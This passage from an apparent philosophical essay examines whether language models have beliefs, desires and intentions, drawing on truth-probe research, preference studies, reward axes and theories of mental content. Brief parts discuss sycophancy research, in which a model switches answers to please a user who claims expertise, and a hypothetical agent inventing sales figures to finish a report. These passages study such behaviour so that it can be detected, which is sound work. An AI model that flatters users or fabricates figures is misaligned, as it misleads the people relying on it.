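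Uniformity seems to me less important than the other requirements. If people's brains turned out to store beliefs about faces and beliefs about arithmetic in very different ways, we wouldn't conclude that people lack either. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal. Failing the use requirement is much more serious, because a representation that the model doesn't use has no causal role.

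### Early searches for a representation of truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations for statements that they had labelled true or false. A year earlier, Collin Burns and colleagues had found a way to do without the labels. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a direction in the activations that gave the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for which this sum was as small as possible:

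(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which stops the method from assigning 50% to every statement.

Both methods failed on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, the accuracy of such classifiers fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the training had included some other negations. Burns's method also gave unreliable results when negation changed the wording. These classifiers had not found anything coherent enough to be a mark of truth.

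Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got much better results with simple, uncontroversial statements and three sizes of the model LLaMA 2. They averaged the activations for true statements, did the same for false ones, and took the difference as the direction of truth:

θ = mean(true) − mean(false)

In the two larger models, probes generalised well to new topics. After training only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", they correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

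Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction θ. They asked the 13-billion-parameter model to label statements about Spanish words true or false while they added θ to its activations or subtracted it. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true statements true, or the reverse. A direction found from statements about cities scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression, a standard way of training probes, classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the direction it found scored only 0.33 and 0.52. So a probe can classify statements accurately using a direction that the model relies on much less than another.

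This is good evidence that the model uses the state to label statements, since that is what it was doing in the test. The test doesn't show whether the same state would affect its advice about umbrellas.

### Why negation caused trouble

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the earlier failures with two directions where others had looked for one. A general direction G separates true statements from false ones however anyone words them. A second direction, P, does the same for ordinary statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. Roughly,

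activation ≈ average + τG + τsP

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. True and false statements therefore differ along G + P when they are ordinary, and along G − P when they are negated. A probe that has seen only ordinary statements will look along G + P. How well it then does on negated ones depends on

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

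The probe does no better than chance if G and P are equally long, and it labels true statements false and false ones true if P is longer. A classifier that used both directions, and was trained on both kinds of statement, was right about 94% of simple statements. In reply to a question about *Truth is Universal*, Bürger acknowledged that G might itself combine several simpler features.

Later work has shown that these results depend heavily on which layer of the model is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and a score of 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary statements about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones. At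 layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for only 9%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers G became dominant, and the same kind of probe then worked on negations too. The two directions seem to be a stage in the model's processing, which ends with something more like a single truth direction.

### Harder questions and sycophantic answers

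Poulis and colleagues also found that for claims that required arithmetic, or counting how many of five cities are in Germany, probes could read the truth only from later layers, and for the hardest claims they never converged on a stable direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction, so probes trained on plain statements did poorly on statements that followed the question. The failure on hard sums is weak evidence against belief, because a model that hasn't worked out the answer has no belief about it yet. The effect of the question is more troubling, because asking people whether Paris is in France doesn't change what they believe.

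Researchers have also tested whether the representation of truth is the same across subjects. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), used over 40 datasets and found that probes generalise better when their training data is more varied. But Azizian (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reported that even mixtures of probes failed to carry over between tasks. Azizian studied whether a model's own answers were correct. A model can believe a wrong answer it gives, so a direction that tracks correctness need not track what the model believes.

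In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile such results. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55, close to guessing, at detecting sycophantic answers. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe with limited training finds a blend of them.

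Their sycophancy test had the model answer a science question, then answer again after reading that the user had a relevant doctorate and preferred another answer. A switch counted as a lie. But the model might have sincerely deferred to the supposed expert, as people often do. In that case, a probe for belief should classify the new answer as sincere, and the test would wrongly mark this as an error. However, the same probes did better on versions of the models that had only learned to predict text, which counts against this reading. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 before further training and 0.62 after it. The further training may have changed how the model represents going along with a user.

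The most important result for representationalism is that steering the model along the narrow directions made it more confident in correct answers, whereas steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction therefore meets the condition of uniformity but perhaps not that of use, while the narrow directions meet the condition of use but not that of uniformity. If use matters more, the narrow directions are the better candidates for beliefs. All of these experiments used open models, which are well behind the leading systems. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better in larger models, so the results may understate how uniformly the leading systems represent truth.

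### Truth, or something that usually goes with it

Even a probe that is right about every test statement may not be detecting truth. Researchers need test statements whose truth nobody disputes, and most of those are also widely believed, easy to look up and accepted by scientists. A probe could have learned to detect any of these properties instead of truth. Burns's method has the same weakness. If most people believe a statement, they generally disbelieve its negation, so a direction for "most people believe this" would satisfy the formula as well as a direction for truth.

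One could test a probe on common misconceptions, such as the claim that bats are blind. If the probe marks this claim as true, it may be detecting popular opinion rather than the model's belief. But the model may have learned the misconception from its training text, in which case the probe has correctly detected a false belief. To tell which, we need to see how the model uses the claim. If it designs a bat house without considering light, that suggests it believes bats are blind. If it does consider light, the probe was probably detecting popular opinion.

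How likely a statement is to be said is easier to separate from whether it is true. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA 2 assigned the highest probability of any country to France, which makes the sentence false. Across Marks and Tegmark's negated statements about cities, the correlation between probability and truth was −0.63, and for negated translations it was −0.89. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than guessing on some of these, so the truth probes must have found something other than likelihood. The separation wasn't complete, because shifting the activations along a direction for likely text still changed the smaller model's labels a good deal, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

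*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, 2025) describes how a network trained to predict text could come to represent truth. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so a network that can tell whether a text is true or false can better predict the rest of it. In a small artificial setting, networks first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved their predictions.

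### Why a list of concepts is not enough

We could use a direction for truth to check whether a model accepts a claim we have already thought of. Chalmers wants to go further and log everything a system believes, wants and supposes as it works. He calls this *thought logging*, and the wider project of explaining systems in terms of such attitudes *propositional interpretability*. A chess program's log might record that it wants to win and is 80% confident that moving its queen would achieve this.

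Researchers can list many of the concepts in a model. They train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to describe the model's activations using a few features from a very long list. One sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge constantly.

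A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model relates them. If the concepts *budget*, *invoice*, *Reports* and *Archive* are active, the model may represent the budget as being in Reports and the invoice as being in Archive, or the other way round. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly solved this for simple statements. They trained some probes to recognise names and countries, and another to detect which name the model had linked to which country. The researchers could use the probes together to detect, for example, that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. But the probes could find only the kinds of fact that the researchers had chosen in advance, and a useful log would have to include thoughts that nobody expected.

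The log must also record whether the model believes, wants or merely supposes each thing it represents. Researchers can train a probe for belief because they know which simple statements are true, but they have no comparable set of examples for what a model wants. Reasoning traces may help with these problems because they come in complete sentences and often mention goals, but *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* warns that they leave out much of what happens inside the model and sometimes misstate why it gave an answer.

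### Belief or acceptance?

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which is taking a claim for granted for a particular purpose. Suppose an assistant plans a trip on the cautious assumption that the drive to the airport takes two hours, though it has good evidence that it takes one. While the assistant plans, the assumption guides its output, fits with its other assumptions, and may affect its answers on several subjects, from breakfast to parking. An internal state that represented this assumption could therefore do well on coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy wouldn't reliably rule it out either, since people often accept things that are true.

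In a person, we can tell belief from acceptance by changing what is at stake, which should affect only what the person accepts. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by examining a single feather. They conclude that researchers should start by studying how models behave in many different settings.

I think this is right about probes trained only on isolated sentences, but researchers have other tools. They could ask the assistant for its best estimate of the driving time, or tell it that arriving early is now as bad as arriving late, and record its activations in each case. If the state that represents two hours disappears when the assistant no longer has a reason to be cautious, that state was an acceptance. They could confirm this by altering the state during planning and checking that the departure time changes but the best estimate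 does not. Friedman and Duede allow for such combinations of methods, and their own proposal includes tools for looking inside models. Behavioural evidence also needs to be supplemented, because the same actions can fit quite different beliefs if we assume different desires.

### Strong on representation, uncertain on action

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a mixed conclusion about whether systems like ChatGPT have beliefs and desires. Their evidence that language models represent the world is strong. They take conditions from several rival theories of representation and argue that models meet all of them. A model's activations carry information about the world, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share some of the structure of what they represent, and result from a training process that resembles selection.

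But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive. Coding agents break a large task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, which suggests that they have such dispositions. On the other hand, users set the agents' goals, many sessions begin with no memory of earlier ones, and small changes of wording can produce very different behaviour. The first two objections seem weak, because an employee can want to finish a task that somebody else assigned, and people with severe amnesia still believe things. The sensitivity to wording is a real problem for representationalists too, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording and not under another hardly has the causal role of a belief.

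Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lead the model to say different things to different people. Evidence from inside the model could help decide between them. Suppose the model tells one user that a museum opens on Mondays and tells another that it doesn't. If the same internal state guides its other plans about the museum in both conversations, at least one of the answers was insincere. If the state differs, either the conversations have different beliefs or the model has no settled belief about whether the museum opens on Mondays.

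## When a system wants something

If a chatbot has a stable goal, such as pleasing its users, whether that goal counts as a desire depends on what desires are. Philosophers have discussed desire much less than belief. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) complained that philosophers had come to accept several dogmas about desire because of this neglect.

### Theories of desire

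Stalnaker's view that desires are dispositions to bring things about is so common that one of its opponents, Timothy Schroeder, calls it the standard theory. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* applies a similar test to AI systems, namely whether a system keeps turning back towards some target whatever gets in its way. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

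In 1993 Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about radios being on. It seems odd to say that he wants the radios on in the way people want things. Some philosophers conclude that wanting something involves judging it to be good. That can't be quite right, because a smoker can want a cigarette while judging that it would do no good, and a dog can want its dinner without judging anything good. A more careful version requires only that the thing *seem* good, as a straight stick in water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight. We would then need to know what it is for something to seem good to a dog or a machine.

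On the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. If pleasure has to be conscious, this implies that only conscious systems can want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object in *AI Wellbeing* that someone could want to do their duty without getting any pleasure from it. Carruthers takes a middle course in *Pleasure and Desire*. He thinks that pleasure and displeasure affect nearly all decisions, but he distinguishes desires that involve such feelings from mere goal states, and says that many philosophers confuse the two.

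Schroeder's own theory, from *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), ties desire to learning. Roughly, a person wants their team to win if representing a win helps to produce the signal that drives reward-based learning, which in people depends on dopamine. On this theory, desire usually causes pleasure and action but doesn't consist in them, so people can want things they can do nothing about, such as for a dead parent to have been happy. The theory doesn't require a body or feelings either, so some AI systems that learn from rewards might have desires.

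### Finishing a report

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to finish a quarterly sales report. The instruction is a sentence in the agent's input. The agent could read it and do nothing, just as an employee can understand an order without wanting to carry it out.

The *training objective* is the quantity that the training algorithm adjusted the weights to increase, such as the average score of the model's attempts. A *reward signal* is the score for one attempt, such as 1 if a checking program found every section of a practice report complete and 0 otherwise. The agent usually receives no such score when it works for a user. The rewards helped shape the agent, but they may have left it aiming to finish reports, aiming to pass checks, or with no aim.

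The agent may also have *habits*, such as putting a summary at the top because nearly every report in its training had one. Psychologists can separate habits from goal-directed actions by making the result less attractive. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food, then gave them the food along with a drug that made them ill. When the rats were later given the lever, which no longer produced food, those with moderate training pressed less, while those with much longer training pressed about as much as before.

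We could test the agent in a similar way by telling it that the company's software deletes all summaries. If it keeps writing them, that looks like a habit. But if it asks a colleague for the figures when the sales database is down, and stops work when it learns that someone has already finished the report, its behaviour depends on whether the report gets done. On the standard theory, that is most of what it takes to want the report finished. However, the radio man could also pass this test by going out to buy batteries.

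### Do language agents already have desires?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have desires according to nearly every leading theory. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters. A program keeps a written record of each character's goals and observations, and repeatedly prompts a language model for the character's next action. One character, whose goals included a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

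A dispositionalist can say that the character wanted to hold the party because it was disposed to do things that would make the party a success. An interpretationist would agree, since little else unites all those conversations. Representationalists look for an inner state with the right content and causal role, and the character's memory contains an English sentence that states the goal and affects what it does. Some philosophers add that desires direct attention, and the program uses a character's goals to select which new observations it attends to. The main remaining theories require conscious feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that intelligent aliens wanted things before we knew whether they were conscious.

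They also need to exclude puppets, which can make all the right movements. They propose that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains that this rules out marionettes and fictional characters but not language agents, because no designer had views about each thing the agents would say. The Smallville characters pass this test less clearly. If the language model itself has beliefs about what a character should do next, it is in much the same position as a novelist, and the character may want a party only in the sense that a fictional character wants things.

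Patrick Butlin accepted in 2024 that the Smallville characters are agents. He holds that an agent must be able to use information about its goals to get better at achieving them over several steps, and the characters' memories allow this. He even thinks they come closer to having desires in one respect than many animals do, because they represent their goals explicitly. But he denies that representing a goal is enough for desire, partly because of cases like the man with the radios, whose urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Butlin adds two conditions.

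One condition is that the system must use the goal in practical reasoning, so that an action counts as a mistake if it doesn't serve the goal. A model trained only to predict text may be producing what a person with that goal would probably do, which isn't always what would achieve it. Whether it has also learned to reason about means and ends depends on its training. Newer agents can meet this condition more easily because their developers reward them for completing tasks, and an action that doesn't help complete the task lowers the score.

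The other condition concerns how desires form and change. People's desires affect one another. Someone who is repeatedly frustrated may give up an ambition, and someone who finds that two aims conflict may drop one of them. Over time this tends to make their desires fit together. The Smallville characters reflect on their memories but don't revise their goals. If nobody ever came to the party, the sentence about planning one would remain.

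This seems too strict as a condition on every desire. Someone who wakes up with a sudden craving for pickles wants pickles, whatever produced the craving and however badly it fits with their other desires. Butlin may be right about the desires that matter most to a person, and *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers a similar distinction between genuine desires and compulsions. For the agent writing the report, the useful question is how far its goal interacts with its other goals. If it had the goal of being accurate but would still invent sales figures to finish on time, and showed no sign of registering a conflict, the two goals would be as isolated as the urge to turn on radios.

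### Must the goals be its own?

Tom Cochrane gives a different reason for denying that AI agents have desires. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), he argues that having a mind requires having goals of one's own. AI agents develop unexpected sub-goals, but these serve goals that come from the people who program and instruct them. Cochrane compares the sub-goals to running past a defender in football, which is pointless apart from the aim of scoring. He thinks living things can generate their own goals because their minds develop out of the processes that keep their bodies alive.

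A person's goal can be their own even if it came from someone else. A woman who wants to be a doctor because her parents brought her up to want it still wants to be a doctor. People got their appetites from evolution, which has no purposes, but they got many of their ambitions from parents and teachers, who do. If a goal had to originate with the person who holds it, few human goals would qualify.

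Perhaps the doctor's ambition is her own because she would keep it even if her parents changed their minds. An agent that drops a report as soon as the user cancels it seems to lack this independence. But most employees would stop too, and the agent may have wanted to finish the report only as a way to help the user. We would then have to ask whether its wish to be helpful is its own, and that wish came from training much as the doctor's ambition came from her upbringing.

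Cochrane's point about life is more promising because it explains why anything should matter to an organism. An animal that doesn't care about food will die, whereas nothing comparable happens to an AI agent that doesn't finish its report. However, people want many things that have nothing to do with staying alive, and a hunger striker may want something incompatible with it. So a connection with survival might explain how desires first arose without being part of what makes each one a desire.

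*Desire homuncularism* suggests that goals can also belong to a system by being made up of the goals of its parts. A company that replaces an employee still aims at profit, but a volunteer club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because those aims came from the members. This gives us a way to check ownership. It also implies that a person's desires are made up of what their parts care about, which is hard to accept if the parts are neurons. Cochrane's requirement seems most plausible if "own" means that a goal is connected with the system's other goals and survives some changes in the system's instructions. Nothing in principle prevents an AI system from having such goals.

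### Consistent choices

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this with language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a single score, or utility, for each outcome that would account for all the choices. The chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

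P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ is an outcome's score, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model chooses A half the time. If A scores one unit more, it chooses A 84% of the time. No set of scores would fit the choices of a model that usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The scores fitted larger models' choices better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

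The choices may be consistent even if the model wants none of the outcomes. A model that had learned how people usually rank such outcomes, and answered accordingly, would fit the formula just as well. Forcing a choice can also make a model with no preference appear to have one.

Economists at the Federal Reserve and elsewhere studied choices with stated payoffs. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten openly available models, the largest of them on only some exercises. In one game, a model divides a sum of money between itself and another player, who has to accept whatever it offers. Most models split the money about evenly. Cook and colleagues explained this with a standard formula for people who dislike inequality:

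U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

The number α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other, and β how much it dislikes having more. If a player has £100 to divide and β is 0.6, keeping everything is worth 100 − 60 = 40, which is less than the 50 from an even split. If β is 0.3, keeping everything is worth 70, which is more than the even split. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models disliked inequality more than people in experiments typically do.

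The models kept more for themselves when the same choice appeared as a currency exchange. People don't usually think they should share the proceeds of an exchange either, so this doesn't necessarily show that the models had no stable concern for fairness. The results of a simulated job search are more worrying, because the models' choices were less consistent and more easily disturbed when they had to accept offers or wait for better ones. The models also mentioned economic research on such games in their reasoning, so they may partly have been repeating what they had read.

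Cook and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient". This inference holds on the hedonic theory but not on the others. In their experiments, the models chose fairly consistently in simple problems, which a dispositionalist would count as some evidence of desire, but much less consistently in problems that take many steps.

A model might still say it prefers one thing and act as if it prefers another. Valen Tagliabue and a co-author compared models' stated preferences with where the models went in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to talk about. According to *New experimental paper on LLM welfare*, the measures supported one another to a notable degree. *AI Wellbeing*, the Center for AI Safety's study of functional pleasure and pain, found that several such measures agree more closely in larger models, and that models try to end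 bad experiences when they can. These results make it less likely that the preferences exist only in answers to one kind of question, but they are still evidence about behaviour.

### An inner state that predicts what a model will choose

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report posted online, searches for the state behind such choices. The researcher gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 10,000 and told it to pick one from each pair and do it. About 15 comparisons per task were enough to estimate a score for each. Scores from three repetitions correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The model tended to choose mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests.

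The researcher then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations as it read each task by itself. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.86. When the researcher left a whole topic out of the training, the correlation on that topic was still 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a probe trained on a simple numerical summary of each task's text. This suggests that the probe did more than learn to recognise a high-scoring topic such as mathematics.

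A stronger test changed the model's preferences. Prompts such as "You hate cheese" changed its choices, and the probe's scores changed with them (a correlation of 0.95 on the tasks the prompts concerned). The probe also predicted choices fairly well when the model played a lover of beauty who finds mathematics repulsive (0.73). It failed when the model played a sadist (−0.16), although a probe trained on a different villain predicted the sadist's choices quite well (0.68).

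To test whether the model uses this state, the researcher added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. On 300 pairs where the model had no firm preference, this changed the chance of its choosing a given task by about 17%. A random direction had almost no effect. So the state influences choice only weakly, and other parts of the network may account for most of the model's choice.

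The state could also represent how much the character in the text would like the task. A similar probe also worked on a version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text, with a correlation of 0.63 on new topics. A model needs this kind of information to predict text, for example to continue a story about someone who hates cheese. But if the assistant is itself a character, a state that represents what the assistant would like and makes it choose accordingly may still be the assistant's desire. The small effect of steering is a stronger objection to that view.

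### Rewards and punishments in a maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, studied what rewards do to a model's activations. They trained language models to move through mazes made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. A model gained 20 points for reaching a triangular ruler, lost 10 for reaching a card index, and lost 0.1 for each ordinary step. After training, they separately averaged the activations for moves that led to reward and moves that led to punishment, and extracted a direction for each.

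The two directions were nearly opposite, and remained so when the researchers swapped the emoji. Outside the mazes, adding the punishment direction made models describe themselves negatively, doubt their answers, refuse requests and keep going back over their reasoning. Adding the reward direction did the reverse. On mathematics questions, activations lay further towards the reward end when the model's answer was right, even among answers given with equal confidence.

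Most of these effects also appeared when the researchers added the directions to a model that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training made use of an axis that was already there, which represents how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals. An outside replication, Hugging Face's *functional wellbeing*, is in progress. It gives a cosine of −0.86 between the two directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. The cosine was 0.15 early in training, and 0.09 in a Llama model that never mastered the maze.

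The axis is an inner state that affects behaviour much more broadly than the one in Gemma does. But representing that things are going well isn't the same as wanting anything in particular. A model could learn to represent this from text, since people write differently when they are succeeding than when they are failing. There is also no good evidence that the trained models like rulers outside the maze. The result doesn't fit Schroeder's theory especially well either, because the effects largely persisted when the researchers trained the models on examples of good moves instead of rewards. An agent that has desires would still find such a state useful, since it would indicate when to change course.

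### Intentions

People can want two incompatible things, such as eating cake and losing weight, but they can't sensibly intend both. They can also intend to do something they don't want to do, such as exercise. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment", following Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Most of the recent work on intention builds on Michael Bratman, who stressed what intentions do between a decision and an action. If I intend to have lunch with a friend on Friday, I stop weighing whether to go, start thinking about how to get there, and turn down anything that clashes.

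Iwan Williams listed five features of intention, drawn partly from Bratman, and compared them with what researchers have found inside language models. In the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he explains that intentions direct behaviour, can concern the near or distant future, can be more or less abstract, involve commitment, and help to organise plans.

One of Williams's candidates is the *function vector*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed models a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposites of words, and found that a small number of attention heads carried a compact representation of the task. If researchers add the vector for opposites while a model reads "common" with no examples, the model produces "rare". The vector is abstract, since it works for many words, and it directs what the model does. His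 other candidate is the "rabbit" representation that was active in Claude before it wrote a line ending in that word. This looks more like part of a plan, because it also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in models with only a billion parameters.

Williams thinks both candidates resemble intentions least in commitment. When Claude was about to write its line, "rabbit" was active, but so were alternatives such as "habit", and each influenced the words that followed. The same poem could therefore end differently on different runs. The representations make some endings more likely without settling on one. He concludes that they resemble intentions in several important ways and differ in others, and that there may be no simple answer to whether they are intentions.

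More recent work shows something closer to a settled plan. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of two to four steps to program in order. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next step, and they could turn this output into a description such as "I'm checking if a word is a palindrome". Descriptions taken at the end of the previous line matched what the model went on to write about 60% of the time. Those taken a little later, but still before the model began the step, matched over 90% of the time. When they inserted the same output into a program in another language, the model usually programmed the same step in that language. Another model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so these figures are somewhat generous.

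The representation also lasted while the model wrote the step, but not because the model carried it forward. The model seems to reread the list as it goes, compare it with the code so far, and work out what remains. Halfway through a step, the researchers changed what the heads read from the list, and the model switched to a different step. A forgetful person who keeps checking a to-do list can still intend to do what is on it, so rereading by itself doesn't rule out intention. But people with intentions also keep going when something unexpected gets in the way, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found that models of this size don't do so reliably.

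The agent with the sales report may keep its plan in its notes. Suppose it has decided to collect all the figures before drafting anything, and halfway through someone offers it a slightly quicker method that would mean starting again. If it intends to follow its plan, it should ignore small improvements like this one but reconsider if it learns that the figures are wrong. Without that commitment, it would reconsider at every such offer and might never finish.

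## Content from information and causes

Researchers called one of Claude's internal states "rabbit" because of when it was active and what the model wrote next. The label is a claim about the state's content, and it could be wrong even if the state clearly affects the output. Many philosophers have tried to explain what gives a state its content without relying on anyone's interpretation. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire whether or not anybody sees it. Perhaps a state of a brain or a network is likewise about cats because it carries information about cats, or because cats cause it.

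### Carrying information

On Fred Dretske's influential account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that a cat is present if the probability of a cat is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* illustrates the role of the receiver's knowledge with a message that John is neither at the gym nor at the office. You can infer from this message that John is at the bar only if you already knew that he was at the gym, the office or the bar.

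Hardly any real signals meet Dretske's standard. A ringing doorbell, for example, doesn't guarantee that there is a visitor at the door, since children sometimes ring it and run away. Scarantino therefore requires only that a signal change the probability of what it signals.

Suppose that a unit in an image network fires for 95% of cats and 1% of other things, and that 10% of images show cats. Out of 1,000 images, 100 show cats, and the unit fires for 95 of them. It also fires for 9 of the other 900. So

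P(cat | firing) = 95 / (95 + 9) ≈ 0.91

The firing doesn't carry the information that there is a cat by Dretske's definition, because the probability of a cat is then 0.91 rather than 1. It does carry information about a cat by Scarantino's definition, because it raises that probability from 0.10. Scarantino measures the amount of information by the logarithm of the ratio, log₂(0.91 / 0.10), or about 3.2 bits. If only one image in 1,000 showed a cat, a firing would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 9%. It would then carry about 6.4 bits, twice as much information, even though there would probably be no cat.

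Neither definition explains how the unit could make a mistake. On Dretske's definition, a signal can't carry the information that a cat is present when there isn't one. The weaker view, which *Natural Information Without Truth* also discusses, allows a signal to do so. But if the unit fires at a fox, that alone isn't a mistake. A firing makes a cat 91% likely, so about 9% of firings should happen when no cat is present. To call this firing a mistake, we need a reason to say that it means "cat" and not "probably a cat".

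Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe someone wearing glasses that swap left and right. At first they reach to the wrong side for things. Their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so a lack of information can't explain why those states are wrong.

Information doesn't determine a single content either. The unit's firing also raises the probability of fur, of whiskers, and of a particular pattern of pixels. Baker and colleagues make the same point about cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. These cells could represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object, or texture. Choosing the most probable content doesn't help, because "a cat or a fox" is always at least as probable as "a cat", and "something that makes this unit fire" has a probability of 1.

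### Horses, and cows at night

Suppose a detector fires at horses and also at cows seen at night. If it represents whatever causes it to fire, then it represents "horse or cow at night" and is right both times, whereas we would like to say that it represents horses and is wrong about the cows. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs, but that person hasn't mistaken the question for a dog, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out. A theory has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about "dogs or questions about Fido".

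In 1977 Dennis Stampe suggested that what a state represents depends on what causes it under normal conditions. In daylight only horses trigger the detector, so its signal means "horse". But something has to make daylight the normal condition. If a farmer had installed the detector to warn of any large animal near a fence after dark, night would be normal and responding to the cow would not be a mistake. It seems we can say which conditions are normal only if we already know what the detector is supposed to represent.

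Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a period of learning. For example, a teacher corrects the learner until only horses trigger the state, and if a cow triggers it later, that is a mistake. Critics object that people never clearly stop learning. This is less of a problem for a network, since its developers stop adjusting the weights at a definite time. Fodor raised a more serious objection, that a cow at night would also have triggered the state if one had passed during training. The state may therefore mean "horse or cow at night" rather than "horse". One could reply that the teacher would have corrected that response, but then the content depends on what the teacher intended, and Dretske meant his theory to do without such intentions.

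Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Cows at night trigger the detector only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, so would cows. But if someone improved its night vision so that cows no longer triggered it, horses still would. The detector therefore means "horse". Similarly, the question about Fido leads to thoughts of dogs only because dogs do.

On Fodor's theory, a state means "horse" only if everything else that can trigger it can do so because horses can. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that an electrode could trigger the state in a brain whether or not horses could, so on Fodor's theory the state would not mean "horse". Researchers routinely do something similar to neural networks by setting activations directly.

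We could perhaps ignore causes that bypass the eyes or the camera, but it would still be unclear why the detector's response to cows should depend on its response to horses. Both animals probably trigger it because they have a similar outline, in which case each response depends on the outline and neither depends on the other. Saying that the detector takes the cow for a horse assumes that it already means "horse". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, attempts to pick out the causes that fix content tend to bring in meaning somewhere.

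### The city, the word or the pattern

Even when only a horse is present, the detector's response has many causes. The horse reflects light, the light affects the camera's sensor, and the sensor produces pixel values. The *distance problem* is to explain why the detector should represent the horse and not the pixels. Unlike the disjunction problem, it concerns causes along a single chain and arises even if the detector never makes a mistake.

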